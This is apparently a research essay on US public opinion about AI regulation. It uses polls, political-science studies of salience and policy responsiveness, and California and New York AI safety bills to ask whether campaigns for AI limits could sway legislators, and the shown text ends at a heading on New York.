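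Repeating the same question with the same list of issues is a better way to measure whether campaigns are succeeding than any single poll, because success means a change in salience. Gallup's series is long and consistent but too coarse to track an issue at 1%. Pew's July and October surveys, or a repeated top-three question, could detect a rise of five points. Comparing a top-two figure from one month with a top-three figure from another would be misleading, since the difference between The Argument's 6% and Rainey's 12% could easily be mistaken for a doubling.

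Legislators act on what they believe voters want, so it also helps to ask the people who advise them. For Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), senior congressional staff picked the three issues they thought would matter most to Americans in the midterms. In the April edition, 93% picked inflation and the cost of living, while 6% picked AI or data centres (7% of Democrats and 5% of Republicans). The staff thought AI mattered to voters about half as much as Rainey's respondents said it did five months later. The 6% figure may be the most relevant one for PauseAI's imaginary MEP.

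The voting arithmetic depends most on whether people will vote on the issue, which these measures capture worst. In the example with 700 supporters and 300 opponents, the campaign could break even if slightly more than 5% of its supporters voted on the issue. If everyone who ranks AI highly were a supporter and voted on it, Gallup's 1% would be 10 people out of 1,000, or 1.4% of the supporters, which is far too few. The Argument's 6% would be 60 people, or 8.6%, which is more than enough. Whether the campaign breaks even therefore depends on which survey question we use, and neither covers whether AI would change a respondent's vote.

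A low score on the open question can be misleading. Fewer than half a per cent of Americans named guns in September 2026, yet the issue has shifted senators' votes near elections. An issue public can be too small to show up in Gallup's results but large enough to worry a senator, if its members vote on the issue and enough of them live in the right states. The gun surveys included a question about whether people would vote only for a candidate who agreed with them on guns, but none of the AI figures in the table comes from such a question.

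Pew came closest with data centres. It asked voters how they feel about political leaders who support building them nearby. 61% of voters dislike such leaders, including 43% of all voters who dislike them "a lot", while 8% like them and 31% don't mind either way. That is a strong reaction, but to a single trait considered alone, and it doesn't show how many of the 43% would leave their party over it.

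None of these questions measures the salience of catastrophic risk. A voter who picks "AI" may be thinking of jobs, children's use of chatbots, deepfakes, a nearby substation or human extinction, and the pollster records the same answer. Half the people in a Pew survey that UA.News cites were seriously concerned about AI's effect on the economy, which suggests that jobs and prices account for a good part of the concern about AI. Pollsters could find out by asking everyone who picks AI what worries them about it and coding the answers the way Gallup does.

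## How firm is the public's support for regulating AI?

Large majorities of Americans tell pollsters they want AI regulated, but support depends on what they would have to give up. In autumn 2026, 86% backed independent safety standards for AI companies, and 52% backed a pause in developing the most advanced systems, the figure that matters more to PauseAI's plans.

### The autumn 2026 polls

The hardest question came from a CNBC poll, for which a Democratic firm, Hart Research Associates, and a Republican firm, Public Opinion Strategies, interviewed 1,000 registered voters on 14–18 October. According to UA.News' *63% of US voters oppose AI data centers near homes*, 52% wanted companies to pause the development of advanced AI until Congress adopts safety rules, and 32% wanted development to continue so that the US would not fall behind China. The other 16% took neither side. But among supporters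 of Trump's MAGA movement, 55% wanted development to continue and 27% wanted a pause.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) reports that 71% of registered voters surveyed in September preferred a candidate who supports stricter AI guardrails. In WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds*, the Quinnipiac analyst Tim Malloy describes the alternative as a candidate who is "more go, go, go". Few people would admit to preferring that candidate. Like Pew's question about data centres, Quinnipiac's doesn't show whether anyone would leave their party over the issue.

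A day later, Quinnipiac University Poll published *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a separate poll of adults. In it, 86% supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed this.

In AP-NORC's October poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) adds that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow.

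None of these pollsters campaigns on AI, so the distance between 86% and 52% probably comes mostly from the questions.

### Why high numbers can mislead

People often answer survey questions about things they have never considered. Converse, whose essay introduced the idea of issue publics, studied interviews with the same Americans over four years and found that many switched sides on a policy, apparently at random. He concluded that they were making up an answer each time because an interviewer had asked.

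Surveys about AI seem to attract absurd answers. An older round-up of polls by the research group AI Impacts found that 6%, 10% and 22% of respondents to three surveys agreed that AI was already smarter than humans. The group suspected that surveys about AI have a high "Lizardman's Constant", the few per cent of respondents who will agree with almost any absurd statement.

People also tend to agree with statements that interviewers read to them. In the 1970s Schuman and Presser, who ran the early gun-permit surveys, had interviewers read one group a statement that individuals are more to blame for crime than social conditions are, and read another group the reverse. Nearly 60% of each group agreed. Questions that make people choose between two positions, as CNBC's did, largely avoid this problem.

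People who agree that AI should be regulated can also disagree about who should write the rules. Gallup found that 97% of Americans agree that AI safety should be subject to rules. But only 54% said the government should write rules for AI companies, and 53% said the companies should write shared rules together (respondents could evidently choose both). In Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, voters had to pick one regulator, and 28% picked the tech industry itself, 26% state governments and 24% Congress. So members of Congress can't assume that everyone who wants AI safety rules would support a federal law.

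Most poll questions about regulating AI don't mention a downside. AP-NORC's respondents rated human control of AI and competition with China separately, so they didn't have to choose between them. Quinnipiac's question about safety standards does mention a downside, slower development. But 77% of the same respondents wanted companies to slow down or stop developing powerful AI, so most of them probably saw slower development as a benefit.

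People can change their answers when a pollster mentions a drawback. Styf's *American voters don't want data centers built in their communities* describes a June 2025 poll of 1,200 registered voters, in which 36% supported building AI data centres in their community. When the pollster mentioned tax breaks for the developers, 23% of those supporters switched to opposing the idea and 69% still supported it. That single objection reduced support to about 25% of all voters. Support for AI rules might fall in the same way.

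Advocates pay for some of the polls that campaigns quote. The AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that 81% of likely voters in competitive Senate states preferred guardrails and 6% preferred no regulation. The institute exists to warn about superintelligence, and its sister organisation lobbies for AI legislation. Its 81% is still lower than the 86% for safety standards in the independent Quinnipiac University Poll. The choice of question is a bigger problem than the sponsor, because a voter who wants light regulation has little reason to choose "no regulation".

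Poll sponsors on the other side can also get large majorities. In September 2025 the Rainey Center, which was about to hold a summit on energy and innovation, found that 71% of likely voters supported "reducing regulatory burdens" to make data centres and energy infrastructure easier to build. Its *Voters Overwhelmingly Support Domestic Energy Independence and Data Security* (2025) presents this as a strong bipartisan consensus. Three months earlier, barely half that share of voters had wanted a data centre in their own community.

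### The same proposal in different words

Pollsters have asked in many ways whether AI should develop more slowly. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* compares its 2023 result with the AI Policy Institute's. Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up* (2024) gave people an argument for each side and a middle option. The table shows these results alongside AP-NORC's and three from the older round-up.

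| Choice offered | Source | Slower | Faster | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down, same pace or accelerate | Public First, in AI Impacts | 33% | 11% | 56% |
| A message for slowing or one against | Data for Progress, in AI Impacts | 56% | 35% | 9% |
| Bigger risk: unchecked AI or regulation that slows it | Ipsos, in AI Impacts | 75% | 21% | 4% |
| Slow down or speed up | AI Policy Institute, 2023 | 72% | 8% | 20% |
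| Too fast, fine or too slow | AIMS survey, 2023 | 49% | 2.5% | 49% |
| Arguments for both sides, with a middle position | Verasight, 2024 | 47% | 24% | 29% |
| Too fast, about right or too slow | AP-NORC, in Los Angeles Times, 2026 | 64% | 8% | 28% |

Across seven polls, the share of people who want AI to slow down ranges from 33% to 75%, so any single figure is a poor guide. But in every poll, more people wanted AI to go slower than faster. Much of the variation depends on whether the poll offered a middle answer. The AIMS survey and AP-NORC both did, and the share who said "too fast" was 15 points higher in 2026 than in 2023. The samples differ, but this is decent evidence that opinion has hardened.

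Support for slowing AI falls when the question is about a specific measure. In December 2025, about 8 in 10 registered voters told Fox News that they favoured careful development of AI, and 2 in 10 preferred to move fast to stay ahead of countries like China. CNBC's question also mentioned China but offered a pause instead of careful development, and 52% supported the pause. Part of the gap comes from the 16% in CNBC's poll who took neither side, but among those who took a side, 62% supported the pause, about 18 points below Fox's figure.

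Timing is unlikely to explain this, since *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reports that AI became less popular between the two polls. The best test would be for one pollster to ask both wordings on the same day, each to a random half of the sample.

Support for stopping AI can depend on what "stop" means. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 30% said companies should stop developing powerful AI systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults from the same month, found that very few thought AI should stop completely and most thought the US must develop AI faster than China. Many people therefore seem to want AI to slow down and the US to stay ahead, and they may not have considered what to do if those goals conflict.

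In 2024 the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, polled voters on the same conflict. It asked whether the US should use its lead to stop any country from building powerful AI, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing, or build it as fast as possible to beat China. Time reported that 50% chose restrictions and 23% chose speed. The 50% is close to CNBC's 52% two years later, so about half the public may be a fair estimate of support for strong limits when the question mentions China.

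In the gun example, 12% of opponents based their vote on the issue. If the same share of opponents of AI rules did so, supporters of safety standards would need a little over 1% of their side to vote on the issue to win, because they outnumber opponents 86 to 9. Supporters of a pause, who outnumber opponents only 52 to 32, would need more than 7%.

### Why people who expect extinction rank other issues higher

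Believing that AI is likely to cause human extinction may have little effect on voters' priorities. In The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, while 6% put AI among their top two issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). One voter in four thought extinction likely but ranked other issues higher.

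That leaves about 2% who both expected extinction and put AI in their top two issues. Roughly 7% of the voters who expected extinction put AI in their top two, compared with 5% or 6% of other voters. The published figures are rounded, so the true difference could be several points larger or zero. Either way, around nine in ten of those who thought AI would probably wipe out humanity cared more about at least two other issues.

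Some of the 27% may have clicked an answer carelessly, but that can't explain most of them. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that in October, 33% of Americans saw a "high risk" of human extinction from the growth of AI. Democrats were more likely to say so than Republicans, by 40% to 24%, and careless answers would not normally divide people by party. Some respondents may still have been expressing dislike of the industry rather than making a considered forecast.

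Jain and his colleagues offer a milder version, in which voters believe AI is dangerous, but the danger stays theoretical to them until it affects their lives. They point out that voters oppose banning automation in most industries but make exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, which AI has already affected most. They compare this with abortion. Polls showed that ending the constitutional right to abortion would be unpopular, but how much it would hurt Republicans became clear only after the Supreme Court ended it.

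Others may feel powerless. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, brought up the *Terminator* films when the Associated Press asked him about AI, then said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". A voter who feels this way has little reason to base her vote on AI, especially if she thinks the parties would handle it equally badly. Few Americans told AP-NORC that either party had an advantage on AI.

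People might also expect somebody else to deal with the problem, as they do with air safety or nuclear reactors. This seems the weakest explanation, because they don't appear to trust the people most likely to do it. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. People can distrust everyone in charge and still assume that someone will step in before things get too bad, but none of these polls measured that.

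Each explanation would call for a different kind of campaign. If people feel powerless, a campaign could offer them something useful to do, such as joining one of PauseAI's local groups. If the danger seems theoretical, more facts about extinction may do little, and campaigns may have to wait for events or talk about effects people can already see. Interviewing the same people again a few months later would help show whether they mean what they say. If many of the 27% changed their minds without any news to prompt them, Converse's explanation would look stronger.

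### From polls to ballots

A ballot measure is a harder test of support than a poll, because people vote on a specific text after opponents have had time to attack it. National polls had shown about 90% support for background checks on gun buyers. When Nevada and Maine voted in November 2016 on extending the checks to most private sales, Nevada's measure passed by less than one percentage point and Maine's lost by 48% to 52%.

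Weak opinions don't explain all of the 40-point difference. Both states have many gun owners, and the people who vote on a measure differ from the adults in a national poll. But voters also had to consider details that the polls left out. In Maine, opponents warned that the measure would affect hunters who lend each other guns. People who are unsure about a law may also vote to keep things as they are. If support for AI safety standards fell by 40 points, it would drop from 86% to 46%.

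Measures against data centres did far better. In November 2026, voters approved 40 of 41 measures limiting their construction, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). The survey researchers who wrote the article had found in an August poll that 65% of Americans opposed data centres in their communities. With opposition that widespread, most measures should pass, so votes on this subject roughly matched the polling.

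The count exaggerates how widespread the result was. Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that worries about the effect of data-centre bans on innovation, notes that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio. Some banned data centres in a city or county, while others only required approval or changed zoning rules. The 41 also include a Kansas measure against a type of battery storage. Opponents of data centres are also most likely to get a measure onto the ballot where they are already strong.

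Support also depends on how far a measure goes. TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026) describes a September New York Times/Siena poll of 1,503 likely voters in which 61% opposed building AI data centres in the US, but only 38% supported a total ban on new ones. Many opponents evidently want conditions on construction rather than a total ban.

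A vote against a local building site is weak evidence of support for rules on the most advanced AI. When people explained their opposition in their own words in the August survey, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or its industry. In the Times/Siena poll, 18% cited distrust or dislike of AI and another 10% cited concerns about its regulation. So perhaps an eighth to a quarter of people have a reason that would also support limits on advanced AI.

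The votes give some support to the idea that people feel powerless, since they acted when they had a direct say. But they gave up little by doing so. A town that turns away a data centre may lose jobs and tax revenue, but its residents can still use the same chatbots, and the developer can build elsewhere. The Cato Institute describes the data-centre measures as the closest AI came to being directly on the ballot. A measure to pause advanced AI would also have to overcome the argument about China, which 32% of voters in CNBC's poll already found more persuasive than a pause.

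## Do governments follow the public more closely on salient issues?

AI risk campaigns assume that governments would act on public support if people gave AI more priority. Political scientists have tested for decades whether policy follows opinion more closely on salient issues. Most find that it does, though majorities often lose on those issues too.

### What attention changes

A politician loses votes for ignoring the public only if voters learn what she did and care enough to vote differently. The example of 700 supporters and 300 opponents assumed that everyone knew where the candidate stood. Suppose instead that the rule is obscure and only one in five supporters hears how she voted. Backing the rule would then gain her about 4 votes instead of 21. The 36 opponents who would vote on the issue all hear, because an organised group writes to tell them.

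If newspapers cover her vote and four in five supporters hear about it, backing the rule gains her about 17 votes. If the coverage also convinces more supporters that the rule matters, so that 6% would base their vote on it instead of 3%, she gains about 34, nearly as many as she loses.

A legislator usually acts before any votes shift, guessing what voters would punish at the next election. Legislators often guess wrong about what their constituents want, but they tend to guess more accurately on issues that voters care about. If an issue never gets onto their agenda, voters' opinion of it has little effect.

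Policy can also match public opinion without politicians fearing for their seats, if voters elect people who already agree with them. Salience helps here too, since voters are more likely to choose a candidate based on an issue they care about. But this route is slower for a campaign, because replacing a politician takes an election, while a sitting politician who fears losing her seat can change her position at any time.

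### The public as a thermostat

The best-known model of how opinion and policy affect each other comes from the political scientist who criticised Gallup's "most important problem" question. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, compared the public to the device that controls a heating system. When a room is colder than the setting, the thermostat signals for heat, and the signal stops once the room is warm. Few voters could say how many billions the government should spend on defence, but many have a sense that it spends too little or too much. This is the public's *relative preference*, R:

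R = W − P

W is the level of policy the public wants, and P is the current level. If W rises by 10 and the government does nothing, R rises by 10. If the government then raises P by 10, R falls back to where it was, although W has not fallen.

A second equation describes the government's half of the relationship in its simplest form:

change in P = g × R

Here g is the share of the gap that the government closes in a year. If politicians ignore the public, g is zero. It should be larger on salient issues, where politicians have more reason to fear losing votes.

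Suppose a country spends £100 million a year on flood defences and the public wants £140 million, so R is 40. The table shows what happens if the government closes half of the remaining gap each year when the issue is salient and a tenth when it is not.

| Year | Salient: spending | Salient: gap | Obscure: spending | Obscure: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| 1 | 120 | 20 | 104 | 36 |
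| 2 | 130 | 10 | 107.6 | 32.4 |
| 3 | 135 | 5 | 110.8 | 29.2 |

After three years, people in the first country have nearly what they wanted. W has stayed at 140 throughout, but polls there would show much less demand for extra spending than at the start. A reader might wrongly conclude that the public had stopped worrying about floods.

Salience also matters in the first equation, because R falls only if people notice that P has risen. If nobody in the second country follows flood spending, people there might keep asking for more even after it reaches £140 million. A politician who wanted to act on public opinion would then have no useful signal.

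Wlezien tested this half of the model, the public's response to policy. The General Social Survey asks Americans whether the country spends too little, too much or about the right amount in various areas. He measured net support for more spending by subtracting the "too much" share from the "too little" share, then compared its yearly changes with changes in inflation-adjusted congressional appropriations between 1977 and 1991.

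On defence, each 1% rise in appropriations lowered net support for more spending by 2.7 percentage points, other things equal. A 1% rise in the combined budget for five social areas (cities, education, the environment, health and welfare) lowered net support for more social spending by only 0.18 points. People hardly reacted to the budgets of the separate programmes, and only the response on welfare was statistically significant.

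The defence estimate comes from only 15 yearly observations, though it barely changed when Wlezien left out the two years with the largest increases. He suspected that defence and social spending differed because of information, since the news covers the defence budget but says little about the budget for urban development, for example. Better-educated people responded more than others to social spending, while people of all education levels responded about equally to defence spending. In the Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left*, Wlezien and Stuart Soroka say that television and newspaper coverage gives people a good signal of which way policy is heading, and that the inattentive pick it up as well as the well informed.

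Americans cared about health and education, but their demand for spending responded to social spending in general, because they could not see what happened to each programme. If voters follow AI policy as loosely, a law on deepfakes might reduce demand for limits on the most advanced AI systems, even though it would not restrict them. No one has tested this for AI.

Wlezien's 1995 results concern how voters respond to governments. *Degrees of Democracy*, by Soroka and Wlezien, extended the model to three Western democracies and found that governments were more likely to respond to voters on more salient issues. Institutions also affected how governments responded. In the United States, where the president and Congress can check each other, presidents' proposed defence budgets have followed public opinion over time, and Congress has then moved the final budget closer to it.

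### How often majorities win

Budgets suit the thermostat model because they move up and down every year. Most laws either exist or don't, so researchers study their responsiveness and congruence instead. Policy is *responsive* if places where more people support a law are more likely to have it, and *congruent* if it matches what the majority wants.

Policy can respond to opinion without always matching what the majority wants. For example, support for a law might be 45%, 55%, 65% and 75% in four states, with a state passing the law only if support exceeds 70%. Policy responds to opinion here, since only the state with the highest support has the law. But the majority gets its way only in the 45% state, where most people oppose the law, and in the 75% state.

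In *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, Lax and Phillips (2012) used national surveys to estimate support for 39 policies in each American state, across eight areas that included abortion, health care and law enforcement. Policy was highly responsive to opinion on the specific issue, even after they allowed for other influences. Yet it matched the majority's view only about half the time, which is no better than chance.

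They also found that salience was one of the three factors that did most to make a match more likely, along with term limits for legislators and how professional the legislature was, meaning roughly whether its members have the pay, staff and time to do the job properly. Interest groups and party control had more effect on which side benefited from a mismatch than on how often mismatches happened.

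Studies of prominent issues tend to find that governments follow the public a little more closely. Matsusaka's *Popular Control of Public Policy* examined ten high-profile issues across the 50 states and found that policy matched the majority's view 59% of the time, nine points better than random choice. Matsusaka (2024) looked at individual legislators in nine states where citizens can collect signatures to force a referendum on whether to keep a new law. The referendum results show what the majority in each district wanted. In 4,094 votes on 32 laws, legislators had sided with their district's majority 66% of the time.

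A law that provokes a successful petition has attracted attention by the time people vote on it, but it may have been obscure when the legislature passed it. The 66% therefore mixes high and low salience, which a test of salience would need to separate. It also counts legislators' votes, while the 59% counts states' policies, so the seven-point difference can't be attributed to salience.

*Democratic Deficit on Salient Issues* comes closer to the campaigns' question because it looks at change over time. It confirms with newer data that states often ignore majorities, but reports some improvement on seven salient health and immigration issues. States were more likely to change a policy to match public opinion when the majority was large. If that holds for AI, independent safety standards, which hardly anyone opposes, have better prospects than a pause, which only about half the public backs.

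The sociologist Paul Burstein reviewed the earlier research in *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy* (2003). He coded the results of studies in major journals and found that opinion affected policy in about three-quarters of tests, and substantially in at least a third of cases. Salience increased the effect. Opinion still mattered when studies took account of parties and interest groups, but he warned that few studies had good data on these groups and that the conclusions might not generalise.

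Researchers who start from polls can study only the issues pollsters ask about, which are mostly those already in the news. *Democracy's Denominator* starts instead from hundreds of issues on the American national agenda between 1947 and 2000, and finds little or no relationship between opinion and policy across them. We would expect this result if governments respond mainly on the issues that get polled, but it also means that the usual studies overstate how much governments respond to the public in general.

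Public attention doesn't guarantee success either. In *The Opinion-Policy Disconnect*, Bartels compared the government spending people wanted with the spending they thought they had, in eight areas and 23 countries. Citizens in every country and every year wanted more spending on health, education, pensions, the environment and law enforcement. Health and pensions get plenty of public attention, so governments that responded well to opinion should have closed some of these gaps. The wording of the survey questions may explain part of the result, since people ask for less spending when a pollster mentions the taxes that would pay for it. Polls on AI rules have the same weakness.

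### The affluent and the organised

When governments don't follow the public, someone else may be deciding policy, as Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page argued in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They took 1,779 proposed changes to national policy from surveys between 1981 and 2002 and checked whether the government adopted each one within four years. For each proposal, they estimated the views of people at the middle of the income distribution and of people richer than 90% of Americans, and included the positions of 43 powerful interest groups.

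Gilens and Page found that average citizens appeared influential when considered alone, but their influence fell almost to zero once the statistical model also included the affluent and interest groups. The government adopted about 18% of proposals that one in five affluent people favoured, and about 45% of those that four in five favoured. Interest groups made a difference of similar size. The government also has a strong bias towards the status quo, and adopted only about 43% of proposals that about 80% of the public supported.

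Critics replied that the middle class and the affluent mostly want the same things, which makes it hard for any model to separate their influence. *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), by J. Alexander Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, re-examined the data and found that the two groups agreed on about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. Gilens answers this kind of criticism by arguing that people who win only because the rich agree with them have no power of their own. That is a fair point about democracy, but the nearly even split shows that the rich did not always win when the two groups disagreed.

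This dispute bears on salience only indirectly, because the main results average over well-known and obscure proposals. The influence of interest groups may well depend on how many people are paying attention, and Pepper Culpepper built a theory around that possibility.

### Quiet politics

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Culpepper asks why France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands adopted different rules on hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against its managers' wishes. These takeovers can lead to mass layoffs, yet the public rarely follows the rules on them. Political parties therefore have little to gain from the subject and mostly leave it to managers, who understand it.

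According to Culpepper, managers' advantage comes mainly from their lobbying capacity and expertise, and much less from campaign donations. Legislators and journalists defer to them on technical questions because neither group has a reason to spend months learning the details. Both advantages weaken when the public starts paying attention, because politicians can then win votes by challenging business and reporters can find readers for articles that question managers' claims.

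Germany is one of his cases. In 2000 the British company Vodafone took over the German firm Mannesmann after a hostile bid that made front-page news. The European Union was then considering a directive that would have made managers stay neutral during a takeover bid unless shareholders approved their defences. German companies lobbied against it, and their government withdrew its support. In July 2001 the European Parliament rejected the directive on a 273 to 273 tie. The takeover law that Germany passed later that year let managers resist a bid with approval from their supervisory board rather than from shareholders.

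Managers got the law they wanted, but it is less certain that the public lost. German unions also disliked hostile takeovers, and many voters probably did too. The case is therefore better evidence about who writes the rules on a technical subject than about whether business can defeat a majority of the public.

He contrasts this with executive pay. Managers have the same expertise and contacts on their own pay, but anybody can understand a large bonus and be angry about it. In 2010, after the financial crisis, the US Congress gave shareholders a regular vote on top executives' pay despite opposition from business groups. The vote doesn't bind the company, which suggests that public attention can get a law passed more easily than it can make the law strict. Officials usually settle the details of a law after the public has moved on.

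Rules for the most advanced AI seem well suited to quiet politics. They involve testing standards and security requirements that few voters will read, and AI companies employ many of the people who understand them. However, the industry now funds super PACs, so its lobbying is no longer quiet. Culpepper's theory implies that a campaign needs public attention to last until officials have written the details. It also suggests choosing demands that ordinary voters can judge without expert help, and a ban or a pause fits that better than a testing standard.

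### How lobbying shows that voters care

Legislators can learn from polls how many people support a policy, but much less about how many would base their vote on it. Ken Kollman argues in *Outside Lobbying* (1998) that interest groups fill this gap. *Outside lobbying* means trying to influence legislators through the public, with letters, protests and advertisements, while inside lobbying means talking to them directly. Kollman interviewed more than 90 leaders of interest groups and other advocates in Washington and concluded that outside lobbying shows legislators how salient an issue already is to their constituents and can also make it more salient.

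A group can use a letter-writing campaign to show politicians how much the public cares about an issue, because the campaign costs more when fewer people care. Suppose the group wants 500 letters to reach a senator. If 5% of the people it contacts care enough to write, it has to contact 10,000. If only 0.5% care enough, it has to contact 100,000. A senator who knows roughly what the group can afford can therefore learn something about public concern from the 500 letters that she couldn't learn from the group's own claims.

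Messages to politicians are weaker evidence of constituents' concern when they take less effort to send. People can now send a ready-made email with one click on a website, which may be why the thousands of emails from ControlAI's UK subscribers produced so few signatures. Visiting a constituency office takes an afternoon, so it should count for more, and PauseAI's local groups are better placed to organise such visits.

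Kollman also concluded that groups with unpopular goals seldom gain enough from outside lobbying to justify it, because it draws attention to a subject on which most voters disagree with them. This fits Culpepper's account of why business prefers issues to get little public attention. A campaign should therefore check which of its demands stay popular under attack before it spends money on publicity.

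### Does salience cause the response?

The main objection to this evidence is that something else may drive both salience and policy. An attack or disaster puts an issue on front pages and also persuades officials that they have to act. If they would have acted anyway, it is wrong to attribute their decision to public attention. This could explain Wlezien's defence data. When Americans' net dislike of the Soviet Union rose by one point, their net support for defence spending rose by 0.66 points that year and another 0.60 the next. The Pentagon and Congress were also watching the Soviet Union, and could have changed spending for the same reason.

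Politicians can also make an issue salient. A prime minister who has already decided to cut immigration will give speeches about it, newspapers will report them, and more people will name immigration as the country's top problem. When the law passes, it looks as if she responded to public concern. Newspaper coverage, a common measure of salience, is especially prone to this problem because newspapers write about what governments are doing.

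A third weakness of comparing issues is that salient ones differ from obscure ones in other ways, which might themselves affect how closely governments follow the public. On abortion, for example, voters have had decades to form views, they can easily tell which side a politician is on, and a legislature can often act by passing a single law. A campaign that doubled the share of people who named AI in a poll would not give AI any of these features.

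The order in which opinion and policy change answers part of the objection. Studies of spending find that policy changes tend to follow changes in opinion, while future policy changes do little to predict current opinion. If politicians usually persuaded the public to support decisions they had already made, future policy changes should predict current opinion better. Public support for more spending also falls after spending rises, whereas one would expect it to rise if governments were talking voters into their plans. But neither finding rules out that the same event may have changed both opinion and policy, with officials taking longer to respond than voters.

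The Senate gun study by Bouton and colleagues handles the problem better because it compares senators near an election with colleagues who have four years to go, and national events reach both groups at the same time. Democrats leaned further toward the gun-rights side when their own elections were near, which is good evidence that fear of voters changes votes. But the study concerns a small, committed minority of voters, and the issue was equally salient to both groups of senators, who differed in how soon those voters could punish them.

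Fear of losing votes probably does make governments follow the public more closely on salient issues, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Most of the evidence on salient issues comes from cases where public attention came with a war, a scandal or a party's own plans. A campaign that raised the salience of AI through publicity alone would make politicians fear losing votes without adding those other pressures, so the response would probably be weaker than comparisons between salient and obscure issues suggest.

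## Is AI regulation held back by low salience or by organised opposition?

Low salience and organised opposition both hold back AI regulation, and which matters more depends on how much a bill demands of AI companies. California and New York passed modest AI safety laws in 2025, when hardly any voters ranked AI as a priority. The strictest rules that the two legislatures approved, which technology companies opposed, did not become law.

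### What each explanation predicts

If low salience is the main obstacle, popular AI bills should stall without much lobbying against them, because committee chairs would not get round to them. The same bills should pass once voters start paying attention, even if companies object.

If organised opposition is the main obstacle, bills should get far enough to worry the companies, then either fail, often because of one official, or lose the provisions that would cost companies most. Public attention should make little difference.

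Three other obstacles could produce similar failures:

- Congress is closely divided between the parties, so most bills on any subject fail there. AI bills should still pass in states where one party controls the government.
- People who want AI regulated may not agree on a proposal. They could then stop bills they dislike but not pass one of their own.
- Officials may fear that limits would let China overtake the United States. They would resist limits on the most advanced AI but accept rules on deepfakes or children's chatbots, which have little to do with that race.

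### Five decisions on AI rules

| Decision | Who opposed it | Attention at the time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | OpenAI, much of Silicon Valley, nine Democrats in Congress | High for a state bill, with film stars and leading scientists taking sides | The legislature passed it and the governor vetoed it |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Technology trade groups, though Anthropic endorsed it | Lower than in 2024 | The governor signed it |
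| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | Technology companies | Low outside the industry and the state capital | The governor signed it in return for cuts |
| Federal ban on state AI laws, July 2025 | State officials of both parties, child-safety groups, musicians | High in Washington | The Senate removed it from a budget bill, 99 to 1 |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No company needed to, since joining was voluntary | High, after the attack on Hugging Face | Companies made promises that no court can enforce |

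The attention column is a rough judgement based on who took part, because national polls are a poor guide to how many people follow a state bill.

### California's two bills

SB 1047 would have covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training, hire an outside auditor every year and be able to shut a model down. They would also have had to send their plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

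California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, despite what Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, calls staunch resistance from many in Silicon Valley. It also had publicity. More than 120 Hollywood celebrities signed a statement supporting it, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio publicly supported it too. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. An override needed two-thirds of each house, which in the Assembly meant 54 votes, six more than the bill had received.

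Newsom (2024), *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". He also noted that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and that he had signed over a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days.

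He was evidently willing to regulate AI but rejected the bill that put the heaviest duties on the largest developers. This fits the opposition explanation better than the salience one. It doesn't prove that lobbying changed his mind, since he may have found the critics' case convincing. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who opposed the bill, also wanted rules aimed at particular uses, such as deepfake pornography.

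Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, also written by state senator Scott Wiener. It requires large developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. The earlier bill would have imposed formal testing and compliance requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California State Senator Eyes Pelosi's House Seat* (2025). SB 53 does not require annual audits, nor does it require developers to be able to shut a model down.

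The two bills come close to a natural experiment. They had the same author, governor and subject, but only the narrower one became law. The comparison is imperfect because Newsom had set up an expert group after the veto, and the Trump administration was trying to stop states from regulating AI, which may have made a state law more attractive to a Democratic governor. But there is no sign that voters had come to care much more about AI, so low salience did not prevent a disclosure law from passing.

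Later events in California fit the salience explanation better. On 9 September 2026, after a summer of alarming news about AI, Newsom signed two bills that set out a framework for independent audits, one of the ideas that had failed with SB 1047. Two more years of experience with AI, or weaker resistance from companies, could also explain why the idea came back.

### What New York cut

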